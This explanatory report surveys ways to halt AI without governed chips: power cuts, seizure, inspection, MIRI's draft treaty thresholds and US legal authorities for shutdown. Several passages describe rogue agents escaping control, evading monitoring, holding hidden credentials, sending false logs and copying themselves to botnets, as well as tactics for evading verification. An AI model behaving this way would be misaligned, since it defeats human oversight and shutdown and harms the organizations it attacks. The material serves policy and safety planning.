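# Halting AI without governed chips: shutdown orders, power cuts, chip seizure and inspection

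## Why a halt might be wanted before governed chips exist

A halt to artificial intelligence (AI) is a deliberate stop to the training or running of advanced AI models. A company might stop one of its own systems, a government might stop every developer on its territory, or several governments might agree to stop together. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, name four dangers that could lead governments to want a halt: AI systems that slip out of human control, malicious use (such as designing a bioweapon), an arms race that ends in war, and an extreme concentration of power. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that argues for a halt, and many people in government and industry reject that argument. A government that sees no reason to halt AI today may still want to know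 whether and how it could do so in a crisis.

### Chips, data centers, training and inference

Most plans for a halt work through hardware rather than through the models themselves, which are files and can cross a border in minutes. An AI chip is a processor that carries out the arithmetic of a neural network, mainly multiplications and additions, in large parallel batches. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia, whose H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Analysts add up stocks of different chips in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the capacity of one H100. An AI data center is a building or campus that houses thousands of AI chips, the fast links between them, and their cooling and power supply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for focusing on hardware: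 large training runs need physical sites and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them; export controls can keep chips from a buyer; and operations can be counted.

Developers train a model by passing huge quantities of text and other data through a neural network and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until the output improves. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A single H100 running at full speed would need about 320 years to do that much arithmetic. Ten thousand of them would need about twelve days, or roughly a month at the speeds that real runs reach, so developers gather chips by the thousand in one place.

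Inference means running the finished model. One copy of a large model may need only a few chips, but a company with millions of users runs many copies at many sites, so inference can use a vast amount of computing in total and little at any one address. This affects which sites a halt has to reach. Barnett and colleagues treat limits on training, inference and post-training (cheaper, further training of an existing model) as separate capacities, and they point out that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to concentrate on where it runs. Training is also becoming less dependent on big sites. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by the standards of late 2026, and a halt at the largest data centers would still stop most frontier training, though that might not remain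 true.

### What governed chips would do, and how ready they are

A governed chip is an AI chip with built-in mechanisms, called hardware-enabled mechanisms, that report, limit or block its use under agreed rules. The chip would report its location by answering a coded challenge from a trusted server, which times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must have come from within 300 kilometers, and several servers together can narrow the area. The chip would meter its use by keeping a count of its operations that its owner could not alter. The most powerful function is a renewable license, a coded permission that expires. Ansari describes one scheme in which a GPU drops to 1% of its normal performance when its license lapses. If such chips were in general use, governments could order a halt by declining to renew licenses, and the order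 would take effect even at sites they didn't know about.

Two proposals from 2024 describe how governed chips could work. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggested chips that would not work without a valid "operating license". Versions of the technology already existed, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, but CNAS thought they needed hardening against sophisticated circumvention. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design called FlexHEG, which puts the AI chip and a second, secure processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. All data to and from the chip passes through the secure processor, which can encrypt or block it. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device wipes its secrets and blows microscopic fuses that permanently disable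 the chip. A quorum of authorized parties, such as several governments, must sign each rule change, and a chip stops working if it misses a regular update, perhaps every three months. Petrie and colleagues expected the research and development to take several years.

In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues graded the technological readiness of each tool for a halt as high, medium or low, where "low" means that it lacks even a functional prototype. They gave a low grade to on-chip location tracking and to on-chip monitoring or restriction of use, and a high grade to periodic inspections and to controls at the level of the whole data center. Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms in April 2026 and reached much the same ordering, finding that inspection is deployable now, while on-chip meters and off-switches still require research and development. This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent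 assessments would be, because Ansari cites Barnett and colleagues' grades. The two reviews differ on location tracking. Ansari rates checks that rely on software and signal timing as near-term, and keeps the lower rating for hardware that can resist serious tampering.

Events have since supported the more hopeful view of software location checks. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (firms that buy GPUs and rent out their capacity) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool against smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The location check began as optional software that uses security features already in the chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports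 that the tool covers about 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement. It also cites an estimate that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighboring warehouses it is in. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), therefore recommends pairing the signals with physical inspections to follow up leads.

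American law is close to requiring something similar, but only for exports. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, and the last senator whose approval they needed gave it on December 3, 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Whether industry can comply is in dispute. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has said that Nvidia staff privately told him the opposite (Newsroom America, 2026, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*). The bill also leaves the method open, so a company attestation or a site inspection could replace a signal from the chip. Rehman (2026), who has no legal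 training, reads the March 2026 text in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* as giving the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose basic mechanisms and perhaps four years to impose stronger ones.

None of this would let anyone switch chips off remotely. Foster's first plan, Reuters reported in 2025, was to track unlicensed chips and to stop them from booting up. But *The Chip Security Act*, a fact sheet from the present bill's supporters, quotes a clause under which nobody may read the law as requiring a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". They cite the clause to reassure chip buyers, and it probably helps the bill to pass. It also means that a government with the law in force could know roughly where many exported chips were and still be unable to stop them remotely.

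### The gap

The chips now in data centers lack the features that would matter in a halt, and owners cannot easily add them. An H100 has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against a determined adversary because anyone with access to the firmware can reach them. Leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop full on-chip metering, according to an estimate Ansari takes from earlier work, and the technology would need another 4 years to spread widely enough. If the firms began at the end of 2026, it would reach general use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

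If every new AI chip were governed, the ungoverned share of total capacity would shrink quickly. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast of a tenfold increase in the stock of AI chips in two years, which would reduce that share to a tenth. But that tenth would be all of today's stock, which was enough to produce today's strongest models, and better algorithms would let its owners do more with it. While governments wait, growth at that pace also adds more ungoverned capacity each year than all previous years combined.

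A crisis could come before governed chips have replaced existing ones. In the "Last-minute Wake-up", a scenario considered by Barnett and colleagues, world leaders do little until AI is very advanced and has already caused substantial harm, then try to stop it with whatever means they have. No one knows how likely this scenario is, but it resembles the way governments have often come to regulate dangerous technologies, and it is the case in which the lack of governed chips would do the most harm.

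### Three aims that need different tools

People use the word "halt" for at least three different things. One is an emergency stop, which halts a particular system or site within minutes to days. The operator's own staff usually have to carry it out, and they usually have to stop inference, because the trouble comes from a model that is already running. Speed matters far more than proving to outsiders that the system has stopped. Axios reports that OpenAI set up a procedure for this after AI agents escaped their controls and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in summer 2026. An automated monitor alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Detection is a weak point. When Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, half of them went undetected in all ten trials. A strong AI system also runs on many machines at once,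 so switching off one of them would not stop it. Governed chips would be of limited help in an emergency, because a license renewed every three months could take too long to expire unless the authorities had shortened the interval in advance.

A national pause lasts months or years and covers a whole class of AI development in one country. The state needs legal authority and the ability to sustain enforcement, but it already has courts, police and regulators, and it does not have to convince a suspicious foreign government. It can also use the records of chip-hours, network traffic and power draw that cloud companies already keep for billing. Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as deployable now. However, customers can still rent computing from providers abroad under laxer rules, and foreign competitors can continue their work.

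Under a treaty between rivals, each side must believe that the other has stopped. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues define verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. They distinguish unilateral means, such as satellites and spying, from cooperative ones, in which the inspected state helps show that it is complying. Petrie and colleagues designed FlexHEG largely for this purpose, as a substitute for the trusted third party that international agreements lack. Draft treaties already exist, but Ansari rates the on-chip mechanisms that would serve them best among the least mature. The lack of governed chips is therefore most damaging to a treaty, which is the approach that could stop AI everywhere.

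### Four blunt measures and three yardsticks

Without governed chips, governments would have to fall back on four older kinds of measure:

- A shutdown order is a legally binding instruction to a developer or data center operator to stop running a model or a facility.
- Curtailment reduces or cuts the electricity that a data center takes from the grid, although on-site generation (generators, batteries or a power plant at the site) may keep it going.
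- Seizure takes the chips away, while sealing disables them where they stand, under tamper-evident seals or cameras that show whether anyone has restarted them.
- Inspection sends people into data centers and other sites to count chips and see whether they are running, and it can include a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a place where another party suspects a violation.

The first criterion for these measures is feasibility, meaning whether the people in charge could carry them out in time with the powers, staff and equipment they have. A power cut that is feasible for a pause announced six months ahead may come too late to stop an agent that can copy itself elsewhere in an hour.

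Verifiability is whether others can confirm that the sites a party has declared to inspectors are off and that it has no undeclared ones. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules about the computations inside data centers today, but could after five years of serious effort. For arrangements to detect and respond to AI emergencies, their answers are "no" today and "maybe" after the same five years. Both are harder to verify than a blunt halt. To verify a limit on training, an inspector must know what the chips are doing, but after a complete shutdown the inspector only has to confirm that they are idle, and meters, seals and visits can provide much of the evidence. This is the main advantage of a blunt halt, and exempting hospitals or existing consumer services removes much of it.

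Undeclared sites are harder to rule out, because visits to known buildings cannot show whether others exist. Inspectors would need to reconcile chip sales with chips found, look for the heat and power draw of hidden facilities, and rely on intelligence services and whistleblowers. They cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, by power use alone, and Ansari found no published study of how often monitoring power use would raise false alarms.

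Political cost is the harm a measure does to those who order it: lost revenue and services, lawsuits, angry voters, and the advantage a rival gains by not stopping. It depends heavily on how long the measure lasts and how many bystanders it affects. Switching off one data center for a day might do a government very little harm, even if the alarm turned out to be false, but a year without AI services would hurt millions of people and firms that had done nothing wrong.

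## What treaty drafts and halt plans ask of existing chips

Most of the detailed planning for a halt on today's hardware comes from MIRI. Its staff have written a survey of verification methods, the readiness review by Barnett and colleagues, and a complete draft treaty. The main outside check is the study by Harack and colleagues at Oxford and 19 other institutions, though one coauthor is a MIRI researcher. All of these are design studies based on how chips and data centers work and on older arms-control treaties. No government has tried any of the plans.

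### Measures that need no new chips

Barnett and colleagues grade 35 measures for a halt and put 15 of them in the top class. These are their grades for the measures that matter most when the chips themselves cannot help:

| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Track chip shipments through makers and distributors | High |
| Inspect data centers periodically or monitor them continuously | High |
| Restrict use at the level of the data center, for example with kill switches or limits on the links between chips | High |
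| Set a computing threshold for training | High |
| Shut down chip factories in a way others can confirm | High |
| Gather AI chips into declared data centers | Medium |
| Decide which data centers need monitoring | Medium |
| Define and ban research into more efficient algorithms | Medium |
| Monitor or restrict use through software | Low |
| Monitor or restrict consumer computers | Low |

A high grade, such as the one espionage gets, means only that no technological hurdle stands in the way. The grades are preliminary and cover only part of feasibility, because they leave out whether a government has the legal power, the inspectors or the consent of its rivals. Still, the lower grades indicate that watching a known site is easier than gathering scattered chips at one site, and that software controls, which need no new equipment, are probably easier to subvert than the alternatives.

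The "Last-minute Wake-up" plan combines these measures for leaders who act only after serious harm. Governments first deal with the immediate emergency, then set up a worldwide system that monitors AI computing and strictly limits how much anyone may use for training. Depending on how far verification has advanced by then, they might let some verified work continue or might have to shut the chips off completely. They would also ban research into better algorithms and restrict the release of powerful models. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt consumer computers, but not if dangerous models have already spread or can be trained with so little computing power that consumer computers are enough.

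They also describe a gentler plan, a moratorium on making new AI chips, which leaves existing ones running. Only a few dozen advanced factories matter, and rivals can see for themselves whether these are operating. But a moratorium helps only if the chips needed for dangerous AI do not exist yet, and they probably would already exist if the danger were recognized only at the last minute.

### When the dangerous system is already running

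In a short appendix, Barnett and colleagues give an initial list of measures for the emergency itself. Responders would first have to find the machines running the rogue system, for instance by tracing its IP address, while trying to stop it from spreading. Cloud companies, online financial services and freelance job platforms could check that each customer is a real person, to keep the system from renting computers, moving money or hiring help. Governments could fix software weaknesses in advance and ask the public not to cooperate with rogue AI. Stock markets, power grids and supply chains would need fail-safes to prevent one failure from setting off others.

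The paper calls shutting the system down "relatively technically straightforward" if it is confined to a few data centers. Shutdown is harder if the system has copied itself onto personal computers or a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. Finding every copy could then be "effectively impossible", and the paper says it is unclear whether any shutdown would work. The last resorts it lists for further research are cutting off parts of the electrical grid, using electromagnetic-pulse weapons to disable electronics over a wide area, and deploying pervasive cyberweapons. Each would do enormous damage to uninvolved people, and none would be certain to reach every copy.

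*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says a halt gets harder every month, partly because running a model takes little hardware. The page describes its proposals as first-draft ideas, but this point is sound, and it explains why MIRI's treaty targets training. Before a dangerous model exists, a government has to watch only places with a great many chips. If it waits until afterward, it may have to search millions of computers.

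### The thresholds in MIRI's draft treaty

The draft is Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It uses "artificial superintelligence" to mean, roughly, AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council, which would act by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would set the detailed rules and coordinate verification.

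The treaty sorts training runs by size. Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they must hand over their code and data for review, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal unless the Technical Body makes an exception for something it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the treaty.

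These limits are low. The European Union's threshold for extra duties is ten times as high as the treaty's ban. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ by mid-2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, puts about 30 above 10²⁵. The authors chose a low limit because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and to leave a margin for better algorithms. They describe their numbers as guesses.

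The draft treaty would let people keep using existing models, which makes it much easier politically than a general shutdown. This permission rests on a judgment from August 2025 that running existing models did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. Models have become far more capable since then. Scher and colleagues accept that once running a model is enough to cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, governments must also control inference, with more invasive measures than the draft contains.

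### From sixteen chips to a hundred thousand

Developers could exceed a training limit undetected on unmonitored chips, so the treaty requires monitoring of every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university lab. Chips count as a single cluster if they are in the same place or networked to work together, so an owner cannot avoid the rule by dividing them among several racks.

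The two limits fit together through simple arithmetic. The time a run takes is its size in FLOP divided by the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the utilization, which is the share of that speed the run actually achieves. At 40% utilization, sixteen H100s perform 16 × 989 trillion × 0.4, or about 6.3 × 10¹⁵, operations a second. At that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 158 million seconds, or five years. The same calculation for larger clusters, next to the judgments of Scher and colleagues about how hard they would be to find, gives this:

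| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Difficulty of finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Likely to be challenging |
| 100 | 3 days | 10 months | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Probably easy |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Easy |

Scher and colleagues give shorter times for sixteen chips, with 10²² FLOP taking a week and 10²⁴ taking two years. They assume 50% utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit. The treaty counts every 8-bit operation in full, so two years is the better estimate for someone determined to cheat. Even two years is slow enough to make violating the treaty with sixteen chips unattractive.

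The weak spot is the case in the middle of the table, an undeclared site with 1,000 chips. Such a site could complete a prohibited run in a month and, according to the draft, might not be found. Much depends on whether sales records, power use and informants can expose a site of that size.

A cheat might also link many small clusters over the internet. The treaty is meant to prevent this by banning such networks and capping the memory as well as the speed of unmonitored clusters. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that a state trying to evade a ban would use this kind of distributed training, and that inspectors may therefore have to watch quite small data centers. Harack and colleagues make a similarly pessimistic assumption, that training across many sites will lose almost no efficiency.

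### Four months to bring the chips together

Article V of the draft gives each country 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to locate all its covered clusters, list them in a register and consolidate them in declared facilities. The register must give the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. Countries must update it at least every 90 days. They must also give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and the Technical Body must approve the move. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction, so a country can't take chips off the register just by reporting them broken.

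Under consolidation, a big data center could stay where it is, in private hands, if its owner accepted monitoring. Smaller clusters might have to move into a larger facility, and their owners would then use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The number of sites must be small enough for inspectors to cover, and the draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any site from an international airport within 12 hours.

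Scher and colleagues think governments could locate the large data centers within days or weeks. Moving the smaller clusters could take longer, because the receiving sites may first have to add space and power capacity. The 120-day deadline is therefore a guess about how long both construction and policing would take, and Scher and colleagues give no detailed schedule for it.

The delay also leaves a gap in enforcement. The ban on large training runs would apply from the first day, but a country's chips might not all be monitored for up to four months. In 120 days, a site with 100,000 H100s could perform about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 400 times the limit. The paper considers a staged schedule, in which sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would be monitored within the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 within the following 30. It also raises the concern that stages would give states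 more chances to hide chips. The staged schedule still seems better, because the biggest sites are both the fastest at training and the hardest to hide.

None of this is suited to an emergency stop. MIRI expects the United States and China to reach such a treaty only in steps, first making joint commitments and tracking their domestic chips, then exchanging information about their most powerful systems and testing verification methods together. A sudden crisis might shorten that sequence, but the 120 days would start only after those steps were complete.

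### Why "off" is easier to confirm than "permitted"

Once the chips are in declared facilities, Article VII requires continuous checks on how their owners use them. Inspectors may work on site, install cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, or repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If the Technical Body decides these methods cannot provide enough assurance, the operator must power the chips off, with continued checks by inspectors or other approved means to confirm they stay off.

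The rule puts the burden of proof on the owner, and it could apply widely from the start. Scher and colleagues think owners could probably bypass any remote monitoring of current chips, so until the technology matures, owners will probably have to accept permanent on-site monitoring or keep their chips off. But the draft lets either member of the Executive Council veto the Technical Body's decisions, so the United States or China could presumably block an order to power off its own chips. It also allows less intrusive checks at military and intelligence sites, where a rival would most fear a secret project.

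Confirming that a whole site is off requires no new science. Inspectors can measure the electricity it draws, find out what generators it has, and perhaps look for its heat with thermal cameras. Scher and Thiergart rate unplugging a data center from its main and backup power as highly feasible in less than a year, assuming political will comparable to that in the United States after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They have low confidence in most of their estimates, but this one is probably right, since operators already know how to turn off their own equipment.

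Scher and Thiergart also describe a partial shutdown, which needs closer inspection because only the AI chips in a building are unplugged while ordinary servers keep running. Cameras or visits could confirm it, most simply if the operator takes the chips out of their racks and stacks them on a table. Relying on power readings alone would be risky. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so 1,000 of them would draw only 1% of that, which ordinary servers and lighting could easily mask, yet they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. Both MIRI documents advise keeping AI chips apart from other computers where possible. Scher and colleagues want this because mixed sites could make it harder to verify how the chips are used, while Scher and Thiergart note that cutting power to a shared building would also stop important work unrelated to AI.

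To confirm that chips do only permitted work, inspectors must tell training from inference, although both are long sequences of multiplications and additions, and must do so while the owner protects its trade or military secrets. They must also account for nearly all of the chips' time. A site with 100,000 H100s can reach the limit in seven hours, less than 0.1% of a year, so records that explained 99% of a year's activity would still leave room for a dozen prohibited runs.

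Scher and Thiergart examine several ways to do this, and each has a serious drawback:

- Inspectors could read the code that the chips are running. This needs little new technology, but it could expose secrets that a government guards as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.
- They could repeat small parts of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust. Nobody has built such a center, and the authors allow one to six years for it.
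- They could infer the work from power use and network traffic. A state could disguise training as inference if it were willing to train perhaps 20% more slowly.
- They could limit the flow of data between groups of chips. Large training runs need fast links among thousands of chips, whereas a group of about 128 can run a text model with only a slow connection to the outside.

The last of these is the most useful for existing chips. It needs special network equipment, cameras and visits, but no access to code, and Scher and Thiergart think it could be in place within a year. It would make large-scale training impractical while letting chat services continue, but it would also hamper models that handle images or video, and better methods of distributed training could defeat it.

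Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about detailed verification, though not for a halt that has to begin now. They find two routes that do not depend on new AI chips. One uses confidential computing, a security feature already in the H100 that lets two parties check a computation without seeing each other's data. The other adds recording devices to the network cables around the chips. They think these devices might take as little as several months to design, build and deploy, compared with several years for new features inside the chips, but they leave open how hard it would be to install a network-wide system at scale. Both routes also need a neutral data center and continuous monitoring of the hardware, so they expect a complete system to take a few years.

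They set aside the option of verifiably powering chips down because, they argue, it would significantly damage a state's AI industry. They do not dispute that others could confirm the chips were off. A government that needed a verifiable halt this year would therefore face an awkward choice, because the measure it could verify best would also stop every useful service on the same chips.

### How better algorithms erode the limits

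Every threshold in the draft depends on a given amount of computing producing a given level of ability, but in the recent history of AI this relationship has never held for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

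At the average rate of algorithmic progress, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without telling anyone. Someone with sixteen chips would need five years to train the 10²⁴-FLOP model today, but could wait eighteen months for better algorithms and then match it with less than a year of training.

The Technical Body could respond by lowering the limits. In urgent cases its director could lower them immediately for 30 days, after which the Executive Council would have to agree. But to keep its present effect, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall quickly, from sixteen H100s to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and a fifth of one H100 after four. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a home computer could reach the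 last figure. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

For this reason the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The authors call this ban controversial and are not excited about it, but they see no way to keep the chip limits meaningful without it. Control over chips helps least with enforcing this ban, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm with little or no computing. Governments would have to rely on interviews, informants and intelligence about a group estimated at thousands or tens of thousands of people. If that effort failed, the chip limits could stop preventing dangerous models from being built, even if inspectors accounted for every declared chip.

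## Who may order a data center to stop: the legal analyses

A treaty binds governments, so a government that signed one would still need authority under its own law to stop the data centers on its territory. A country that paused alone, or that faced a single runaway system, would need the same authority. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper released on October 28 by the Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University, is the closest study of whether American officials have it. The paper concludes that if an AI system escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut off its electricity.

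The paper covers emergency stops at the places where models run, but not training or other countries. It also excludes misuse by a person and ordinary breakdowns, because in those cases the government can order an owner to act. Jeff Colgan, the lead author, is a political scientist. He and his colleagues call their work a diagnosis and include a list of open research questions. Nobody has tested the paper's legal conclusions in court.

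### Six rungs, from detection to the grid

Colgan and colleagues rank the possible responses to a rogue system in order of escalation. Cutting the power comes last because it is the most costly and least precise.

| Rung | Response | Who acts | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer, or the firm running the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
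| 2 | Disconnect it from the network voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent holds passwords, tokens or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force a disconnection from the network | Internet carriers and exchanges, owner of the building | One missed connection is enough to defeat it, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
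| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

The lower rungs already show some weaknesses. The paper cites signs that agents in tests can evade monitoring, and cases where agents have acquired and used credentials their operators didn't know about.

They illustrate the problem with an invented case. A developer licenses a closed frontier model to a mid-sized firm, which trains it further for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation data center, a building whose owner rents space and power to other companies for their computers. The license restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the finished agent or its hardware, so the developer can't shut the agent down. Over several weeks, the agent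 breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials under the firm's billing account, and nobody has the complete list needed to revoke them all. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the people trying to keep it out. It also sends the firm false logs that show nothing wrong.

At that point the building's manager could still switch off the leased machines, but might well hesitate. The tenant would deny that anything was wrong, its logs would support the denial, and cutting off a paying customer could lead to a lawsuit. A court order could settle the matter, but only after a delay.

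Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable system could itself cause many safeguards to fail together, by deceiving or coercing the people who would order a shutdown, or by taking over the computers that would carry it out. They expect that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilization. They also think a shutdown is unlikely to work at all against an agent that can move to new machines faster than anyone can detect it and issue an order. The law therefore matters most for a moderately dangerous system on hardware that someone has identified, a case that also seems more likely than a catastrophe to come first.

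### Why officials could not simply call the utility

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways a power shutdown could fail. For example, the machines that host the agent may be hard to find, the site may have backup power, or it may be unclear which institution has the authority to do what. Finding the machines is difficult because the sites that could run a model are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could train one.

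Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that power grid rules do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial customer in an emergency caused by a rogue AI. The rules' drafters never had to consider a building whose computers could act without human direction and harm people thousands of miles away.

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act is the nearest thing to a federal power to unplug a data center. It lets the Energy Department issue emergency orders to the electricity industry. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that the department has generally used it to let generators run as much as they can during heat waves and cold snaps. In summer 2026 the department also used it to let grid operators move data centers off the grid in extreme heat, though by July the operators had not needed to. These orders respond to electricity shortages,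 and a data center drawing its usual supply on a mild day doesn't cause one, whatever its computers are doing. A data center taken off the grid during a shortage can also keep running on its own generators.

A determined president might stretch the section anyway. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the second Trump administration has used powers meant for wartime and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring aging coal plants. According to the paper, this has expanded the president's role in running the grid at the expense of the expert regulator, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. A Harvard analysis, *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026), finds that the coal orders depart from historical practice and rest on "shaky legal ground". The orders show that utilities can receive, at short notice, instructions that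 Congress probably never imagined. But they keep power flowing, and they have still led to litigation. An order to cut off a paying customer would be more novel and would harm its target more immediately.

The Brown finding depends heavily on the phrase "within the law". An official could call a utility and ask it to cut a data center's power, and the utility might agree. But its lawyers would want to know who would pay if the alarm proved false, and no statute now specifies that.

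### Stretching the powers that exist

In a July 2024 memo, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, examined whether existing statutes would let the government track and license AI chips, the training of frontier models and their release. It concluded that they would not, but ranked the statutes that could provide part of that authority, deliberately including some whose use would face serious legal challenges.

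The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, separates two powers in its first title. The first, which agencies use routinely, lets the government have its orders filled before other customers' when it buys goods a company already sells. The second lets the president compel companies to accept contracts and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary, which could in theory support a halt. According to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the government might allocate chips only to companies that met its licensing conditions, or order companies that didn't to put other work ahead of dangerous frontier models.

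The memo calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the law and considers it unlikely. No administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, federal agencies used the act's priority orders to speed up production of masks, ventilators and vaccines, never to prevent production. Courts might also object, because under the major questions doctrine they expect clear wording from Congress before they accept that it gave the executive a vast new power. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. In March 2026, by contrast, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the act can override state laws and contracts that impede energy production, though the National Law Review expects litigation over that too. When Rozenshtein wrote in February, Congress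 had extended the act only through September 2026, so an order issued now would also depend on a further extension.

Section 708, a less coercive part of the act, may be more useful for a pause. Rival companies that agreed to stop training larger models would risk an antitrust suit. Section 708 gives them a defense if the president has approved the agreement, and the 2024 memo specifically mentions voluntary agreements to pause or slow the growth of training runs. The companies would have to want the pause, and one holdout could ruin it. Still, of the existing powers under the act that the memo reviews in detail, only this one could stop several developers at once without a dispute over whether Congress allowed it.

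Emergency economic powers fit less well. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act applies to threats that come wholly or largely from abroad, and it works mainly by blocking dealings in which foreigners have an interest. It could cut off a foreign customer of an American cloud company, but it is poorly suited to an American firm's agent running in an American building. The Supreme Court struck down tariffs that rested on this act, which makes a bold new reading of it riskier. The memo gives a lower rank to section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, an emergency power over communications equipment. Someone might invoke an old law like this at the fifth rung of the Brown ladder.

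Export law is the only power that has taken a frontier model offline, through a Commerce Department order to Anthropic in June 2026. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds the order's legal basis plausible, but an essay in the Harvard Law Review questions whether letting someone use a model counts as a "release" of controlled technology.

Colgan and colleagues regard the courts as the realistic route when private firms will not act voluntarily. Federal rules allow a judge to issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side, normally for up to 14 days. The government would still have to name a defendant, show a legal right to relief and persuade the judge that the harm was imminent. In the Brown example, it would have to do this while the tenant's records showed nothing unusual. Even if the process took only a day or two, the agent could use the time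 to copy itself elsewhere. Companies can seek restraining orders too. Rozenshtein expects that a company facing an order under the Defense Production Act would comply under protest, since defiance is a crime, and immediately ask for a restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. A halt that relied on a strained reading of a statute might therefore last less than a week.

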